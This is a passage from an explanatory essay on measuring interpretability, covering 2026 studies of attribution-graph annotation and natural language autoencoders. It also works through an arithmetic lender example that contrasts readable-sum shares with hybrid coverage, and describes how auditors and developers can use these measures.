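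Figures from 2026 measure different things. Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026), in *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, automated the grouping of related features, which can take a researcher one to two hours per graph. They tested their system on a small Google model, using 100 prompts with a known intermediate step, such as recalling Texas to name the capital of the state that contains Dallas. The system found the step in 97. This is much easier than explaining the model's response to an arbitrary prompt, because the researchers knew what to look for.

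They also made graphs for 1,000 Wikipedia snippets and used a language model to choose ten for people to review. Two of the ten were interesting. People didn't review the other 990, so this doesn't mean the method explained only two prompts in 1,000.

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) measures how much information a written explanation preserves. One network describes the internal state of a language model in words, and a second tries to reconstruct that state from the description. The reconstructions recovered 60% to 80% of the variation, but the descriptions still made false claims about the model's input at a substantial rate. The share recovered was also a poor guide to the quality of explanations across models. It was lowest for Claude Opus 4.6, whose explanations were the most informative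 on four of five tests.

### Ninety percent of every score or sixty percent of cases

Suppose two lenders each receive 1,000 applications. The first approves anyone who scores at least 50. A readable sum accounts for 90% of the points that go into every score, and a black box adds or subtracts the other 10%. If two applicants both have a readable sum of 45, the black box can add 5 points for one and subtract 5 for the other. Their scores are then 50 and 40, so the lender approves one and rejects the other.

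This lender's coverage is zero under the strict definition because the black box contributes to every score. The second lender uses a hybrid with 60% coverage, so it can give 600 applicants a complete reason but cannot explain any part of the other 400 decisions.

Comparing the lenders requires knowing how often the black box could change the first lender's decision, because that lender's 90% is a share of points and the other's 60% is a share of decisions. The black box can change the decision only when the readable sum is at least 45 and less than 56.25. Below 45, the largest possible addition still leaves the score under 50, and at 56.25 or above, the largest possible subtraction still leaves it at 50 or more.

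If 300 applicants fall in that range, the readable sum settles the other 700 decisions, which is more than the hybrid's 600. The lender could then use the two values as a gate to build a hybrid with 70% coverage, without changing any decision. But if 800 applicants fall in the range, the readable sum settles only 200 decisions, even though the 90% figure is the same.

This conversion requires a guaranteed limit on the size of the correction. PIE has no such limit, so its readable part alone can't guarantee what the final decision will be, even if the correction is usually small.

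### Which measure answers which question

None of these averages explains why a lender refused a particular applicant. With a hybrid, the applicant needs to know whether a rule decided their case and, if so, the complete rule. With an additive model, they need the readable sum, the correction and the cutoff, which together show whether the black box changed the outcome. If the lender offers a post-hoc rule, they need to know its precision. At 95% precision, about one in 20 people who match the rule get a different prediction.

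Coverage is more useful to an auditor who wants to know how many people can't get a complete reason. An auditor who can only submit cases can't compute coverage, but can still measure fidelity and precision and look for faults.

Liu and Yang tested this kind of audit by planting a flaw in 24 of their 32 stroke models, such as risk estimates that were too low for one group of patients. GPT-6 Astra found the planted flaw in 69 of 72 attempts. But of the 1,089 reported problems that the researchers could check, 60% failed their test, mostly because the effects were real but too small to count. A program written to look for such flaws found all 24, so an auditor who knows what to look for may not need a language model.

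A developer choosing a design can compare the accuracy–coverage frontier of a hybrid with the accuracy of an additive model, with and without its correction. If the hybrid's accuracy falls as soon as coverage rises above zero because the black box is slightly better on every case, a readable model with a small correction may work better.

A developer of a language model may care less about the share of decisions explained than about finding the cause of a particular fault. Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or other languages. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' explanations suggested that the model was treating the users as native speakers of those languages. This led them to training examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but left the answer in the original language.
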